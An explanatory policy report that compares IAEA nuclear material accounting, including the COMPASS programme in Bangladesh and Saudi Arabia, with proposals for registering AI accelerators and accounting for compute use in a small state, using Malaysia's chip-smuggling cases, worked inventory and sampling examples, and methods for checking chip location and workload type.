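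A research reactor's accountant may handle a dozen movements of fuel a year and know every element by sight. A power reactor has hundreds of fuel items, and its spent fuel contains many significant quantities of plutonium. The regulator also needs rules and staff in place before the fuel arrives, because the first report is due within weeks of its arrival.

Bangladesh's nuclear regulation act of 2012 already covered the national accounting system but left the details to more than 30 planned regulations. In 2024 the IAEA and Bangladesh reviewed the safeguards regulations and met to check the state of the country's accounting procedures. The IAEA also gave a webinar on management systems, trained staff of the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority in nuclear material accounting, and held a mock inspection at Rooppur.

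The IAEA has not described the exercise in detail. In a rehearsal of this kind, the inspectors arrive at the gate, ask for the ledger and the list of items, and try to trace some of the entries to a delivery note and a physical object, as they would on a real visit. The problems are often mundane. The person with the password may be on holiday, or the operator's list may number the storage positions differently from the labels on the racks. In a rehearsal, somebody notes the problem and fixes it, but in a real inspection it becomes a discrepancy that the IAEA has to resolve and that counts against the state's record of cooperation.

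Classroom training cannot easily reproduce any of this, so the exercise seems worth the money, and it was well timed because the plant was still under construction. The first few stocktakings at Rooppur will be the real test. If Bangladesh reports the results on time and its counts match what inspectors find, COMPASS will plausibly deserve some of the credit, along with the plant's supplier and the operator's own training.

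### Voluntary money

The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections. Its work to build capabilities, including those of national systems, depends heavily on voluntary contributions (IAEA, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, 2026). These contributions fund most of COMPASS. By early 2025, nine states had given money for the 2024–2026 cycle: Australia, Belgium, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The amounts are not public.

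Eighteen states, including the United States and Russia, and the European Commission support the programme with money, help in kind or both. The help in kind includes expert time, study visits and legal advice. Many contribute through the programmes they already use to support the IAEA's safeguards research and training, so they do not need a new budget line.

Russia is also building Bangladesh's reactors at Rooppur. The IAEA does not publish which partners it has matched with each country, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia is training the Bangladeshi regulator that will check Russian fuel. Russian experts know the fuel best, and a rule excluding them would waste their expertise. But Bangladesh should also have a partner with no commercial interest, and the limit of three partners allows for one.

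Voluntary funding lets the IAEA run the programme without persuading all its members to raise the regular budget. It also makes a three-year workplan depend on donors who decide year by year, and the IAEA twice asks for more money in its progress brief. In 2026 the IAEA began an initiative to get donors to commit to sustained funding for particular areas, such as training.

Money or staff time also limits how many countries can take part. In 2019 about 45 states had laws that did not cover all safeguards matters. At four countries per three-year cycle, the IAEA would need more than 30 years to work with each of them once.

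### Saudi Arabia, from recipient to donor

Saudi Arabia still had an original small quantities protocol when it joined the pilot. In June 2023 it received a certificate for taking part (Arab News, *IAEA recognizes Saudi Arabia’s role in Compass nuclear initiative*, 2023). That September its energy minister told the IAEA's General Conference that the kingdom would move towards full safeguards (World Nuclear News, *Saudi Arabia reiterates plans for nuclear energy*, 2023). The protocol ended on 31 December 2024, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. By then the first regular cycle was under way, and Saudi Arabia was one of its donors.

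This is the clearest change in any COMPASS country's legal duties, and the order of events is consistent with the programme having helped. An official who has drafted accounting procedures with IAEA experts can tell a minister that the country is able to carry out full safeguards, which gives the minister less reason to delay.

However, Saudi Arabia already had a strong reason to act, because it was planning its first nuclear power plant and could not have kept the protocol once the plant was running. Other states took similar steps without COMPASS. The United Arab Emirates rescinded its original protocol. In the same twelve months as the Saudi change, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia replaced theirs with the revised text, and none of the five had been in the programme. The IAEA had been pressing every state with the old text to do this. COMPASS may have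 made the Saudi change easier or quicker, but it is hard to argue that the change depended on it.

Saudi Arabia could afford to hire its own advisers, so a critic might also ask why voluntary contributions went to it. But it lacked experience more than money, and experience is difficult to buy when most of the people who have it work for other governments or for the IAEA. Saudi Arabia's later contribution repaid at least part of the help. The IAEA's June 2025 list of 18 partners doesn't include Saudi Arabia, perhaps because it covers only help in kind, as the previous year's list did. If so, Saudi Arabia is giving money but not yet experts.

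### Activities, rules and reports

| Kind of result | Pilot, seven states | First regular cycle, four states |
|---|---|---|
| Activities delivered | 96 | 16 in 2024, and 20 between July 2024 and June 2025 |
| Laws and rules adopted | New "laws, regulations and/or procedures" in the seven states, without a list | Reviews held for Bangladesh and Ghana, no adoption reported |
| Reporting to the IAEA improved | No figures | No figures |

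The public evidence is good only for the first row, and even there the totals need care. The two figures for the regular cycle overlap by six months, so they can't be added. Eight of the 16 activities in 2024 were kick-off events and bilateral meetings. Of the other eight, five were for Bangladesh and three for Ghana. Bolivia got only kick-off events and meetings that year, and Cameroon got only those and an advisory mission. A workshop with a ministry and a one-hour webinar each count as one activity.

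The evidence for the second row is Malaysia's account, the end of the Saudi protocol and the IAEA's general statement about the pilot. It shows that some rules changed in some countries, but not how many of the new rules bind the people who hold nuclear material.

There is no public information for the third row, although the purpose of the exercise is to produce better reports. The 2019 effort with the 19 states did worse by any reasonable expectation, but it is the only one of the two for which the IAEA has published a result measured in documents received.

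COMPASS's critics can therefore say that the IAEA counts its activities but never measures their effect. The IAEA's own planning document defines an output as a product or service delivered and an outcome as the benefit or change that should follow, so the 96 activities are outputs. The IAEA has promised a final report on the 2024–2026 cycle and a long-term evaluation of the programme's lasting effect on the countries' accounting systems. Aparo told a symposium in Vienna in November 2026 that the first regular cycle was complete, Xinhua reported, but by early December there was no public sign of a final report or of which countries would be in the next cycle.

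That answer is partly fair, because a law reviewed in February 2025 may not take effect until 2027, and an evaluation at the end of the cycle would wrongly record it as no change. The workplans do have indicators, and the IAEA may have reason to keep them private, because they list each country's weaknesses. The answer is weaker for the pilot, whose seven countries finished in March 2023 and have since had time to send three full years of reports.

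The IAEA already has most of the data it would need. It knows when every report arrived and which ones it had to send back, and its internal questionnaire on each state covers how well the national system performs. It could publish how many of the eleven countries reported on time before they joined and how many do now, without naming any.

A before-and-after count would be misleading, though, because countries tend to join when their duties are about to grow. Bangladesh will have far more to report once Rooppur is running, so it could send more late reports even if its office has improved a lot. A fairer test would compare countries in the programme with similar countries that applied and did not get a place, if there were any. Donors would again pay most of the cost. The IAEA lists the ability to strengthen national systems and "monitor and measure progress" among the 17 capabilities for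 which it most needs outside support.

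## Counting AI accelerators in a small state

Malaysia left the COMPASS pilot in 2023 with better licence conditions for people who hold uranium, but it has no comparable records of AI accelerators. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his government could not enforce American limits on these chips "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

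### What Malaysia's permit rule leaves out

Malaysia is a large market for AI chips. Its data centres have attracted nearly 100 billion US dollars of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and the government has approved 117 projects.

In 2025, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The rule is still in force and gives customs officers grounds to seize a shipment. On 15 October 2026, officers inspecting a consignment in the free trade zone of the country's main airport found 30 servers with AI chips, worth about 12.2 million dollars and listed in the paperwork as electric components. Customs linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June that involved 72 servers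 (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)).

The permit rule applies to chips that leave the country or pass through it. A company that imports chips and installs them in Malaysia needs no permit under this rule, so the permits do not show who holds chips in the country. If 200 chips disappeared from a data centre, the government would have no earlier count to compare with a new one, and would have to rely on an airport inspection to find them.

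The missing list became a bigger problem in November 2026, when the United States blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, and six affiliates on suspicion of diverting Nvidia hardware to China. Malaysia told its data centres not to deal with them. Banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

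Then a new US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a US licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. The bureau, which runs US export controls, will consider import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms may still change.

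A national register would have let the minister say within a day which Malaysian sites held chips belonging to the seven firms, but it would not have stopped the blacklisting.

### Who registers, and from what size

This example uses an invented country whose only large data centre holds 5,000 accelerators and belongs to a foreign company. All figures for the site are illustrative. The example assumes, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every accelerator is an Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, and that each server holds eight.

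The operator, meaning whoever runs the building, should have to register, because its staff can check the chips in person. The legal owner may be a leasing company abroad that has never seen them. Importers, dealers and repair shops should also have to register, even if they hold only one accelerator, because chips change hands there and a dealer may sell its stock within a week.

The state needs a size threshold for deciding which data centres to register. Nuclear accounting has no threshold for plutonium, so the state must account for even the few grams in a university's old neutron source. A threshold makes more sense for accelerators because most of the uses that worry governments need large numbers of them, and a register of every workstation would overwhelm an office with two officials.

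The threshold should measure performance, because one newer chip can do the work of several older ones. US rules use total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The November rule treats a data centre's service to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau as significant above a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s would reach that total.

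A small state could set its own threshold at about one million, or 64 H100s in eight servers. Anyone who wanted to keep 760 chips unregistered would have to spread them over a dozen sites. The state should also add up the chips at all the sites one owner controls, as the US rule does for linked data centres.

The authority can easily find the large site through the power company, because its 625 servers draw about six megawatts before cooling. Sixty-four accelerators use less than 100 kilowatts, which is normal for a commercial building, so the authority has to find small holders through customs declarations and suppliers.

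### What each entry records

| Field | Invented example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 1650-2231-0417 | Identifies the same item at every count |
| Model | H100 | Gives the performance that counts towards the threshold |
| Owner and ultimate parent | Leasing company, US parent | Shows which foreign licence rules apply |
| Operator | Data centre company | Names who must answer questions |
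| Location | Hall 2, rack 14, server 3, slot 6 | Lets an inspector go straight to the item |
| Arrival | Date, supplier, customs declaration | Can be matched with the exporter's records |
| Status | In use, spare, at repairer, scrapped | Explains why a chip is not in its slot |

A chip register has to record who owns the companies that use the chips, which nuclear accounts can mostly leave out. According to guidance of 31 May from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), whether a chip needs a US licence can depend on where its user's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A takeover can therefore change a chip's legal status even if the chip doesn't move, so the operator should have to report changes of ownership as well as location.

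Each accelerator's serial number is on a label inside the server, but a software command lists the numbers of all eight accelerators, and a script can collect 5,000 of them in minutes. An operator could also write a script that prints false numbers. The H100 partly solves this problem because Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip. An inspector can send a random number, have the chip sign it with the key, and check the signature against Nvidia's certificates. A reactor's fuel element, by contrast, has only an engraved number, which a thief could copy onto a dummy.

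### How chips enter and leave the books

Each import needs two reports. The importer gives customs a list of serial numbers with the declaration, and the operator confirms them when the chips reach the data centre. If 400 chips clear customs and 392 arrive, the authority can ask about the missing eight, which make up one server, while the driver still remembers the trip. When chips are falsely declared, as at the Malaysian airport, neither report exists, and the state needs records from abroad.

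When one company resells a chip to another in the same country, both should report the sale. The national total stays the same, but the chip moves from one site's account to another's, as uranium does when it moves between material balance areas.

Repairs will cause the most errors. A faulty accelerator goes back to the manufacturer, and a replacement arrives with a different serial number. The technician may not think to report the swap, because the slot simply works again. If a site swaps 150 chips a year and records none of them, its total will be right but 150 entries will be wrong. Each swap needs one entry for the chip that left and another for its replacement. The hospital that replaced its radiotherapy machine had to report two movements of uranium for the same reason.

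Records of scrapped chips deserve the most suspicion. Buyers in countries that can't import new accelerators still want old ones, so a chip listed as scrap may be running abroad. Nuclear inspectors worry about overstated waste for similar reasons. The authority could require operators to keep crushed modules in a cage until an official has compared their labels with the register. If crushing destroys the labels, the official should read them beforehand and watch the modules being crushed.

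Chips in transit are the hardest to classify. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state is not responsible for nuclear material merely because it crosses the state's territory. Malaysia has accepted more responsibility than this for chips, perhaps because the syndicate used the airport. A small state with a busy free trade zone should probably leave chips in transit out of the register and have customs record their serial numbers separately. Otherwise, thousands of chips that stay for one night would clutter the national accounts.

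### Fourteen missing accelerators

During the year the invented site receives 400 accelerators, of which 150 replace faulty ones and 250 are additions. It sends the 150 faulty ones back to the manufacturer and scraps another 40:

5,000 + 400 − 150 − 40 = 5,210

The staff then take stock. They find 5,196 accelerators whose serial numbers are in the register and no others, so 14 are missing.

As with the reactor's fuel elements, measurement error can't explain the gap. The operator has 14 serial numbers, each with a rack, a slot and an arrival date, and has to find out what happened to each one.

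Eight of the 14 were in one server. The operator shipped it to the manufacturer on 30 December, and a clerk recorded the shipment in January. Four more are on a technician's bench in the next building, and the last two can't be found.

Two missing H100s are about 0.04 per cent of the site's computing power, so their loss matters more financially. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized were worth about 400,000 dollars each, or about 50,000 dollars per accelerator if each server held eight, so ordinary theft is a good first guess. The authority can send the two serial numbers to the police, customs and the manufacturer, which it could not do for lost uranium powder. The manufacturer may recognise the numbers if somebody later asks for a warranty repair.

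Checking serial numbers can reveal substitutions even when the totals agree. If the staff had counted 5,210 chips without reading the numbers, ten registered chips could have been stolen and replaced with ten unregistered ones, and the balance would still have been zero. A misread label also makes one registered number appear to be missing and one unknown number appear to be present. If the two numbers differ by a single digit, the cause is probably a typing error.

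### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| | Nuclear material | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Grams and kilograms, or fuel items | Single chips with serial numbers |
| Expected gap | Zero for items, a small error for powder, gas and liquid | Zero |
| Change during use | A reactor uses up uranium and makes plutonium | None that affects the count |
| Time in the books | Often decades | Commonly about five years |
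| Movements in a year | About a dozen at the research reactor described earlier | 590 at the invented site |
| Amount that matters | Agreed significant quantities | None agreed |
| Detection outside the site | Radiation and traces on surfaces | No comparable signal when switched off |
| Use from abroad | Impossible | Routine |

Accelerators are easier to account for than nuclear material because a state can count them one by one, as a library counts its books. It needs no laboratory or statistician to balance its accounts.

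Trade is a much bigger problem. The data centre moves about as many accelerators in a week as the research reactor moves fuel elements in a year, and it uses ordinary couriers. A chip that leaves the site without a record can be in another country before a monthly report like those for nuclear material is due, so operators should report departures in advance.

Hardware turnover limits the effect of an incomplete first count. Most of the accelerators a state misses will be obsolete within a decade, whereas missing some uranium may leave an error in its accounts for 40 years. A register that listed only newly imported chips would cover most of the country's computing power after a few years.

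The lack of a significant quantity for accelerators is a harder problem, because the IAEA designs its nuclear inspections around one. No government or international body has agreed on how many accelerators would justify alarm, and the number would fall as chips improve.

### Sizing an inspection

The operator in the example says that 5,196 accelerators are present. An inspector who doesn't want to open every server can test this with the formula that IAEA inspectors use for sealed items:

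n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of missing items the inspector wants to be able to detect, and β is the acceptable risk of finding nothing wrong when d items are missing. The formula gives n, the number of items to check.

If the inspector draws n serial numbers at random, each missing chip has a probability n/N of being drawn and 1 − n/N of being overlooked. The probability of overlooking all d missing chips is then roughly (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

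If 52 chips are missing, or one per cent, and the inspector accepts a 5 per cent risk, then:

n = 5,196 × (1 − 0.05^(1/52)) ≈ 290

So about 290 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. At five minutes each, they would take one person three working days. The number of checks needed depends heavily on d.

| Missing chips to detect | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,936 |
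| 14 | 1,001 |
| 52 | 291 |
| 760 | 21 |

In the last row, d is the number of H100s that reaches the American limit. An inspector looking only for losses on that scale could finish in a morning. A sample of 290 would have a 55 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 14 chips. Almost no sample will reliably detect the theft of one chip, so a state that cares about single chips has to rely on the operator's full count.

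If the inspector finds nothing wrong in the sample, she can be fairly confident that fewer than about 50 chips are missing, but she can't conclude that none are. One missing chip in the sample is enough to justify a full count.

She could save time by opening 36 whole servers, which also gives about 290 accelerators. This works about as well if the missing chips were taken one at a time from many different servers. But if a thief took seven complete servers, with 56 accelerators, the 36 servers would include at least one of the seven only a third of the time, compared with 96 per cent for 290 serial numbers drawn separately. She can easily fix this by walking along the racks and counting all 650 servers, then using the sample to look for machines with empty slots.

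She should also choose some slots in the racks and look up their chips in the register, because a sample drawn from the register can't include an accelerator that nobody registered.

An operator with two data centres and a week's warning of an inspection could move several servers between them by van and show the same machines twice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects on these grounds to a US bill that lists "periodic" audits or inventories as one way to verify chips. Rehman writes that inspections have to be random or at very short notice. This is right, and the state needs only a law that lets inspectors in without an appointment.

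### Manufacturers' records

A small state might avoid much of this work by asking manufacturers for their lists of serial numbers. A few companies design nearly all advanced accelerators and already record these numbers, so their lists are the most complete at the moment a chip is made. The News International reported that Malaysia requested essentially this, and that the list would let it track shipments in a public registry. A public registry would also show thieves and competitors where the chips are, so the government might do better to publish only totals.

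A sales record shows only the first buyer. An accelerator may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a leasing company before it reaches a rack, and its owner can resell it a year later. Even the American government had no information on where the chips were, according to TechSpot's report on an early plan for chip tracking. The November rule will give the government more information through licence applications and sellers' reports. But the rule covers only five named countries, and the reports go to Washington, not to the country where the chips are.

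Supporters of an international registry answer that every reseller could report too. Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed one in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which sellers and resellers would keep the record of each chip up to date. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that governments monitor the chip supply chain to prevent anyone from building up a large untracked stock, and then inspect how owners use their chips. No international registry exists. The closest provision in legislation is a clause in the US bill that would let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and end user. Rehman argues that the bill should require these records, partly because a later treaty might need them.

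A state that keeps its own register could also compare it with sales records, much as the IAEA matches exports with imports. If the manufacturer shipped 5,650 accelerators to the country and registered sites account for 5,400, the authority knows to look for the other 250 and can ask for their serial numbers.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require exported chips to come with some means of verifying that nobody has diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

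To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. A chip moved to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from a server in Kuala Lumpur, needs at least 25 milliseconds to reply, so it can't pass as a chip still in Malaysia.

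The former engineer Tim Fist said the method would show which country a chip is in, according to TechSpot. That may overstate its precision for a small country. Singapore is about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, which adds three milliseconds to a signal's round trip, and ordinary network equipment can add as much. The check is good at showing that a chip has not gone to China, which is Washington's main concern, but it can't show which of two neighbouring data centres holds the chip.

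The bill's supporters have the stronger case on whether the method is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do it. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. It objects to the industry's demand for validation at global scale because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet already uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

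It is harder to say whether the checks would resist cheating. A chip that is never connected to the internet sends no replies, and a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a cheap device in the right country to answer in its place. Supporters can argue that a missing reply is still useful, because the bill would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. But honest operators who keep their machines offline for security would then face regular visits.

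The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and in mid-November negotiators were considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was expected in December. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original. The requirement would apply when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it might never cover the 5,000 chips already installed at the hypothetical site.

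### Why a small state still needs its own register

A national register would miss smuggled chips, because smugglers won't declare them. It is also only as reliable as the government that keeps it. A state that wanted to help a neighbour obtain chips could leave a data hall out of its accounts, just as it could under-declare uranium. Critics can reasonably ask why another government should trust the register over the manufacturer's figures, since the manufacturer has less reason to lie about that country.

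The best reply is that the other two methods can't replace an on-site inspection. A sales record can indicate that 250 chips are missing, and a chip that stops reporting can indicate that something happened to it, but somebody then has to enter a building, open a server and question the person in charge. In most cases only the national authority has the legal power to do that. The authority also learns about resale, scrapping and repair from the companies doing them, information that a factory in Taiwan or a server in California doesn't receive.

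If a small state can take only one step this year, it should ask its data centres and the manufacturers for their records of accelerator serial numbers. In a state with one large site, that could take a few weeks. The law, inspections and rules for dealers can come later. Location checks would help most in the months between counts.

None of these records would show who is using the chips. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. The November rule restricts this only above the 12 million limit. An accelerator can be in its registered slot with the right serial number and respond to every location check on time, while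 a customer unknown to the authority uses it all year.

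## Accounting for compute use and stored model weights

To find out what registered accelerators are doing, a state has to account for compute as well as chips. An inspector who miscounts drums of uranium can count them again later. But an accelerator-hour, meaning one accelerator available for one hour, is gone when the hour ends, whether or not anyone used it, so accounts of compute depend on records made at the time.

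Model weights pose the opposite problem because they last as long as anyone keeps them, and anyone who can read the file can copy it perfectly without removing the original.

### A balance of accelerator-hours

A data centre's capacity is easy to calculate, because it depends only on the number of accelerators and the length of the period. An authority can then ask the operator to explain all of it:

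available = metered jobs + idle + downtime + unexplained

If the invented site has 5,000 accelerators throughout a 90-day quarter, it has 5,000 × 24 × 90 = 10.8 million accelerator-hours. The split below is illustrative.

| Line | Accelerator-hours (millions) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Metered jobs | 7.9 | Scheduling logs and customers' bills |
| Idle | 1.9 | Power readings and the chips' own counters |
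| Downtime | 0.8 | Repair tickets and the hardware register |
| Unexplained | 0.2 | None |
| Available | 10.8 | Hardware register and calendar |

The last 0.2 million hours, just under 2 per cent of the total, are the counterpart of material unaccounted for. The authority should look at how they are spread. If they amount to 27 minutes a day on every accelerator, they are probably the time that software takes to start a job and clean up after it. If they all belong to the same 93 accelerators, running day and night for the whole quarter, somebody is using about twelve servers that nobody pays for. The total is the same in both cases, so the operator has to supply figures for each server.

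A careful cheat would keep the unexplained line small and record the hidden work under an innocent-sounding heading. The idle hours could hide nearly ten times as much work as the unexplained line, but they are easy to test because a busy accelerator draws several times as much power as an idle one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 63 to 96 watts on an idle Nvidia A100, which can draw 400 watts at full load. An inspector can check downtime against the repairs in the hardware register, since a server that spent a month at the manufacturer's should appear in both.

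### From hours to operations

Legal limits on AI training use operations, so at some point the authority has to convert. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that cloud providers do this for each customer:

operations = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

They would then compare the result with the accelerator-hours on the customer's bill. An H100 has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A reasonable assumption for this example is 40 per cent utilisation, the share of that peak the chip achieves. The site's 10.8 million hours are 3.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so the whole quarter yields about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the unexplained part accounts for about 3 × 10²³ of them.

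The figure for hours is much more certain than the figure for operations, which depends on utilisation. The quarter's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.9 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. Operators can't simply use the "utilisation" that a chip's software displays, because it is usually the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, and it can be 100 per cent while the chip works at a third of its peak.

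An authority also shouldn't apply the average to hours it can't explain. Someone secretly using 93 accelerators might run them harder than a paying customer would, and might use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. At full speed in that format, the unexplained hours could yield 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about five times the first estimate.

The chip figure also goes out of date. The B200, from the generation after the H100, performs more than twice as many 16-bit operations a second. A site with 5,000 B200s would perform over 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the same quarter at the same utilisation. The accounts should therefore record accelerator-hours for each chip model, to be converted to operations only when needed.

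### The thresholds now in force

AI has no agreed significant quantity, but legislators have written several thresholds for the compute that goes into one model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. The last column shows how long the invented site would need to reach each threshold if it did nothing else.

| Rule | Operations | Status | Time for the whole site |
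|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | In force | 58 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | 19 months |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Rescinded in January 2025 | 19 months |
| Proposed treaty ban on training new models | 10²⁴ | Proposal from 2025 | 6 days |
| Proposed treaty ban on fine-tuning existing models | 10²³ | Proposal from 2025 | 14 hours |

The 0.2 million unexplained hours represent 3 × 10²³ operations, about 3 per cent of the EU threshold and 0.3 per cent of California's. A regulator concerned only with those two laws could ignore the hours. Under the proposed treaty, the same gap could hide three prohibited fine-tuning runs. The government must decide which limit it is trying to enforce before the authority can decide how much effort to spend on the unexplained hours.

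Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The company that provides the model then has extra duties, including safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The duties apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever they were trained. A training run in the invented country could therefore trigger European obligations without that country's government ever hearing about them.

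The threshold may change. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass it, and that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. A state can apply a new threshold to old jobs if it has recorded their hours, but not if it has recorded only whether each job was above or below the old threshold.

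The compute that counts legally also differs from the compute a meter records. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for these models include the operations used to generate private synthetic training data, but exclude evaluations, failed experiments and recomputation. In recomputation, a chip recalculates some intermediate results that it lacked the memory to store. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An authority that didn't know about recomputation would find 50% more compute than declared and suspect a hidden job.

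The Commission accepts an estimate of training compute accurate to within 30 per cent, whereas the IAEA expects a uranium fuel plant to close its material balance to within 0.3 per cent. At the threshold, a 30 per cent margin is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the compute represented by the site's unexplained hours. So a state could use a company's legal declaration to catch a large mismatch, but not to account for the last few per cent of the balance.

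### Who holds the records

| Holder | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre operator | Power draw, repairs, which servers were busy | Who the end customer is |
| Cloud provider | Each customer's name, bills and allocated chips | What the customer runs on other clouds, or inside its own software |
| Customer | Which model the job trained or ran, and why | Nothing relevant, but it has the least reason to tell |

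One company may play two of these roles, or all three if it trains its own models in its own building. At the invented site, the foreign owner may not bill for its internal jobs, so the authority would have to ask for the scheduling logs.

Metering can show an inspector that a customer used 2,000 accelerators continuously for six weeks, which looks like training, or that demand rose each morning and fell each night, which looks like a service answering users. It can't show her what data went in, what the model can do, or whether the customer was working for somebody else. The customer's line of business can help her judge whether a claimed use is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars of compute on weather simulations.

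Going further than this would conflict with customers' legitimate need for secrecy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports objections that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules, and doubts whether large-scale checks on the content of jobs would be legally and commercially viable. A small state that depends on one foreign investor has little power to insist on such checks. It could reasonably ask for the customer's name and ultimate parent, the hours by chip model, and whether the job was training, without inspecting the job's content. Avellar and Grunewald would similarly limit reports to large customers and collect them twice a year.

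### Work that crosses borders

Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and rents a third of the capacity in each of three countries. Each country records 4 × 10²⁴, well under the EU threshold. All three records are accurate, but none of the governments knows that the model exists. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this compute structuring in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. The term comes from money laundering, where criminals split a large deposit to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Rahman's modelling suggests that training spread over many small sites could also escape rules that register only large ones.

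The IAEA matches one country's uranium exports with another's imports, so uranium can't easily disappear in this way. When a foreign customer rents accelerators, only data crosses the border, and no agency matches the two countries' records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. That would work among a few large providers that already answer to one regulator. It would be harder for a small state, which would need another government to accept its figures and share its own in return.

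For now, such a state can at least record the registration number of each foreign customer's parent company and the customer's hours of use per quarter. If three governments later compared their records, they could identify a parent company whose subsidiaries used compute in all three countries.

### Checking what a job really was

The balance can be complete but false, because an operator could log a training run as customer service. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups published ways to test such logs.

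The cheapest method uses nine counters that Nvidia chips already have, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without access to any model or data. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs. The method suits a provider checking its own tenants, but it works for checking the operator only if something stops the operator from altering the counters.

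An inspector can avoid that problem by measuring from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. They distinguished between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were new to their software.

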